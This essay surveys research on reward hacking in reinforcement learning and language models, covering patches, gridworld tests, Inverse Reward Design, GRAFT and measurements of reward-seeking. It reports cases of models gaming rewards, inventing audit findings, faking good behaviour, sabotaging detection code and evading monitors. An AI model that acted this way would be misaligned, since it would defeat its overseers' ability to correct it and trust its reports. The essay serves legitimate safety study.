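The surveys of practitioners showed that designers mostly patch reward functions after a failure, but they don't always have to wait for one. Knox and colleagues found faults in reward functions for driving by arithmetic, and Xiaomi's developers used an agent to look for exploits and repaired many that had never appeared in training.

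How many exploits a patch prevents depends on the kind of patch. The Qwen coding model is probably the closest real case to Yudkowsky's story. Its developers removed the links to the published fixes, and later in training the model restored them. Dynalize's developers retrained their reward model against the bad habits they had found, and most of the habits that appeared next were new. But a potential-based reward rules out every profitable loop, including loops nobody has seen, and locking the tests worked better for Wu and Tang than any penalty for tampering with them. The premise fits lists of forbidden behaviour much better than it fits changes that remove the opportunity for that behaviour.

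The evidence that stronger optimisers do worse is mixed. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks scored lower on the true reward in five of nine cases. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of some gridworlds designed in 2017 for safety research. Each task has an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, for example, the observed reward penalises a dangerous shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but a safe agent avoids the shortcut either way.

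They trained four sizes of one model, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both measures, so the gaps below came from it. The figures are approximate.

| Task | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
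| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

In Absent Supervisor the gap was about 15 points at both sizes, but the larger model earned more of the hidden reward. The problem persisted but did not get worse, although the researchers ran out of budget before the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks had converged.

Boat Race is a grid version of CoastRunners in which the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the best possible observed reward is about 50 and describe completing laps as the best policy. If so, the observed reward already favours the wanted behaviour, and the models failed to learn it because they never tried a lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help in Absent Supervisor, and a bonus for more random choices didn't help in either task. A stronger optimiser might well do better in Boat Race, whereas the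 pessimistic argument predicts that it would do worse.

They also tested four larger models without any training on the tasks. The prompts left out the goal, so some failures came from confusion. In Boat Race, for example, one model's hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 when the prompt asked it to complete laps. Confusion also made another model look safe in a task about accepting interruption, where it earned a near-perfect hidden reward because it mistook the off-switch tile for an item to collect.

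Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that hidden failures are already a problem. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may be useless later. They add that reward hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and that some have caused real-world incidents. Developers could still investigate those incidents and retrain, and a failure that would prevent them from doing so remains hypothetical.

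### Learning the rule behind the patches

One reply is that a system could treat patches as examples of a more general rule. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after the next patch. The post proposes that the robot should look for what the patches have in common and infer that it should not break vases. The hope is that a robot with enough patches about cats, paintings and drunk owners would also infer that it must not imprison children.

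Developers can now write a general principle and have a language model interpret it for each answer, so nobody has to list the colours of vases. It is less clear whether the interpretation holds up once training optimises against it. A commenter on the post points out that learners tend to prefer simple rules, which helps when the intended rule is the simplest one. If people give the reward by pressing a button, however, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than any rule about vases. The post's author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

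In a discussion on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that maximising a goal with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and for that reason doubted that anyone sensible would build an advanced system that way. He expected developers to look for designs that do not maximise an explicit formula at all. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would still end up searching for the highest-scoring option. Current practice partly supports both views. Companies use learned rewards and written principles, but Cursor, Xiaomi, and Baldo and colleagues have also added penalties for particular bad habits.

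### Finding faults sooner

Better models can also help find faults. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover behaviours the researchers had planted in them. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and also did well on targets that had learned their hidden behaviour through training.

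Rosu and Wang also had to debug the auditor's reward, because the auditor hacked the first two they tried, by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it had not established. They switched to a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, and mixed in targets with nothing to find so that false alarms would be penalised. This is encouraging, but an unknown fault in a new model, unlike a planted behaviour, has no known answer against which to score the auditor.

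Developers may also be able to predict some failures before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, borrows a method from population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts, and g is the difference in average rescaled reward between rollouts with the behaviour and rollouts without it. Let L be the behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). Under GRPO,

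dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π),

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. The formula follows from how GRPO compares rollouts with their group's average. Those with the behaviour sit (1 − π)g above the average and those without it sit πg below. Each kind pushes the policy in proportion to how common it is, so the two pushes have the same size, κηgπ(1 − π), and opposite directions. The log-odds change by the difference between them, hence the 2.

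The product π(1 − π), where π is the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, is 0.25 when π is 50% and about 0.01 when π is 1%. With the same difference in reward, the rarer behaviour's log-odds change about 25 times more slowly. A rare hack therefore spreads slowly at first, but a penalty removes it just as slowly. Beam's developers compared 318 training runs and report that changes to the reward function accurately predicted reductions in misbehaviour.

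This weakens the premise that patches must follow failures, at least for behaviours developers have thought to measure. The formula cannot help with a strategy that has not yet appeared in any rollout, such as the imaginary AI's brain surgery.

Hu and colleagues propose a repair, GRAFT, that does not rely on detecting every hack. When a monitor flags a hack, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could also remove hacks that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the task. They tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

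The last safeguard is correction after release. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o's flattering update within days, and Cursor argues that real users expose hacks that a simulation would reward. Both work only if someone notices and objects, and if the harm can be reversed.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so when the robot later encounters some, its reward function returns a meaningless value for it and the robot may drive in.

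The method starts with a model of how a competent designer chooses a reward. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the average true value of the behaviour that the reward produces in her training environment, and β measures how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer Alice's possible goals from the reward she wrote. Her training map contained no lava, so a goal that penalises lava and one that rewards it would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore equally likely under both goals, and the robot can tell that it doesn't know how Alice values lava.

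The system still has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose each step loses 1 point. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes 8. The lava might be worth 10, 0 or −10 points, with equal probability.

| True value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

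A robot that maximises average reward takes the direct route, just as it would if it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the detour, because it has the best worst-case reward.

In simulated grids where lava covered 5% of the test map, this robot entered the lava less often than one that optimised its reward exactly as written. It avoided lava even when it had no label for it, only raw sensor readings that differed from those of familiar ground. The method also handled a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors had always given matching readings in training, but in the test some squares registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot went to a target that registered on both.

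A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to need to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and it solved a planning problem for every candidate reward, which is feasible on a small grid but not for a language model.

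The idea also assumes that the designer got the reward roughly right for the training environment, but five of the 30 participants in the Hungry Thirsty study submitted rewards that failed even in the easy layout. Still, it answers part of the pessimistic argument, because a system that treats a penalty for heroin as evidence about what the programmers want also has some evidence about what they want regarding cocaine.

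### When training changes more than the reward targets

A faulty reward can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies traits that training amplifies although the reward does not target them. It derives a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form equates the change in a trait's average with the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success, so any trait that is more common in high-scoring answers spreads. The paper's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. OpenAI's goblins may have spread this way, alongside playfulness.

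The most worrying example comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious requests and reason about harmful goals, none of which the reward had targeted. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

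A small change to the training prompt, presenting cheating as acceptable in that setting, reduced the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the model learned from them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* offers the explanation that training determines a model's actions more tightly than its motives. A model that cheats against instructions may learn that it is a system that breaks rules, but it has no reason to learn this when cheating is allowed.

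This makes it riskier to leave a known reward loophole open, because the damage may spread beyond the task. It also offers a stopgap for loopholes nobody has found. The experiment's setup made the effect more likely, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the cheats and chose environments where those cheats worked. The result shows that the spread can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does.

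### Does the reward become the goal?

The imaginary AI in Yudkowsky's story wants what its formula rewards. Alex Turner, who later worked on GRAFT, objected to that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this can happen without the system representing the reward, let alone wanting it. The CoastRunners boat circled for points without any concept of a reward function. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses the boat to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeking model can still behave properly, for example if it decides not to cheat on a test because it thinks a grader would probably catch it.

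Whether trained models seek reward is therefore an empirical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests this by comparing two copies of the same model. The researchers trained one copy on invented documents in which graders preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its graders prefer in 80% of its programs and the second uses that same style in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that follows the leadership's preference.

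They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and developers, stayed fairly flat. In honesty tests, the late version's willingness to break a promise or falsify a log depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like that could pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to be rewarded. They also checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

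This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though it comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, repeated the test on an open model, Olmo 3, and found no such increase. A course project is a weaker test, and the two models' training differed in many ways, so this result does not refute the o3 finding. It does suggest that training on verifiable rewards does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

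The variety of the training tasks may explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which a system can learn a separate trick for each environment or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Each trick improves only with practice in its own environment or similar ones, while the general habit can improve with practice in any of them. If the habit gives some advantage at the start and transfers at least as well as the tricks, it wins out when the environments are varied enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere.

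Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and researchers from four organisations, turns such arguments into a quantitative framework. The framework breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. Adding variety to training is a standard repair. Varied opponents improved GT Sophy's driving, and Clark and Amodei suggested training on many games to teach the boat common sense. But if the toy model's conclusion about variety holds for large language models, variety on a much larger scale could also teach a language model to look for the grader.

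However, a system can be dangerous without pursuing reward. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a health assistant with a reward based on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. A powerful planner could force the user to exercise forever without considering its own reward signal. Turner's objection counts against one route to a bad outcome, but it does not solve the ordinary problem of a badly specified reward.

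### What carries over to stronger systems

Some lessons from games and chatbots should apply to stronger systems. Training exposes gaps between a reward and its designer's intention both in gridworlds with four-number rewards and in the largest language models, though the algorithms are quite different, and nothing suggests that more capable systems will be exempt. Patches also need retesting as the learner improves, because they can start working, as GT Sophy's contact penalty did when the agent drove better, or stop working, as the Qwen developers' patch did.

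The claim that the gap between reward and intention must widen with capability is an extrapolation. Scale made the problem worse in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations but not in others, and most of the controlled comparisons use models far smaller than commercial ones. The claim that a system would deliberately hide its faults is a larger extrapolation. The o3 result makes it more plausible, because a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader might behave differently when it expects no grade. But Højmark and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's behavior was to those beliefs, which doesn't show that it planned to deceive.

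Optimistic inferences warrant the same caution. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o because it still controlled the model and the harm had become visible over a weekend. This case supports patching when faults are visible, reversible and minor. It provides little evidence that patching would work for a system that acts for months before anyone can judge the result.

### A field of reward function design

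Byrnes thinks reward design gets far too little attention. He writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet reversing two numbers in the reward of a program like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself, would make it expert at losing instead of winning.

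Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. Because a reward function can respond only to lies it detects, this sensible-sounding penalty is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea. Google's accidental penalty had this problem, and so does any monitor whose verdict feeds into the reward.

The proposal concerns a general agent that learns mainly from reward, as AlphaZero did. No such system exists yet, and Byrnes considers it much harder to align than today's language models. One commenter replied that language models raise many of the same questions, now that companies train them with a reward that another model derives from long written principles.

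Byrnes wants researchers to look for entirely new forms of reward, starting with the human brain. In Byrnes's account, innate drives such as pain and hunger act as a reward function, and people who learn from them often end up caring about others. *Reward Function Design*, a companion post, treats this as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that is not ruthless. But neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain relies on reinforcement learning, and Byrnes acknowledges that human drives only sometimes lead to compassion.
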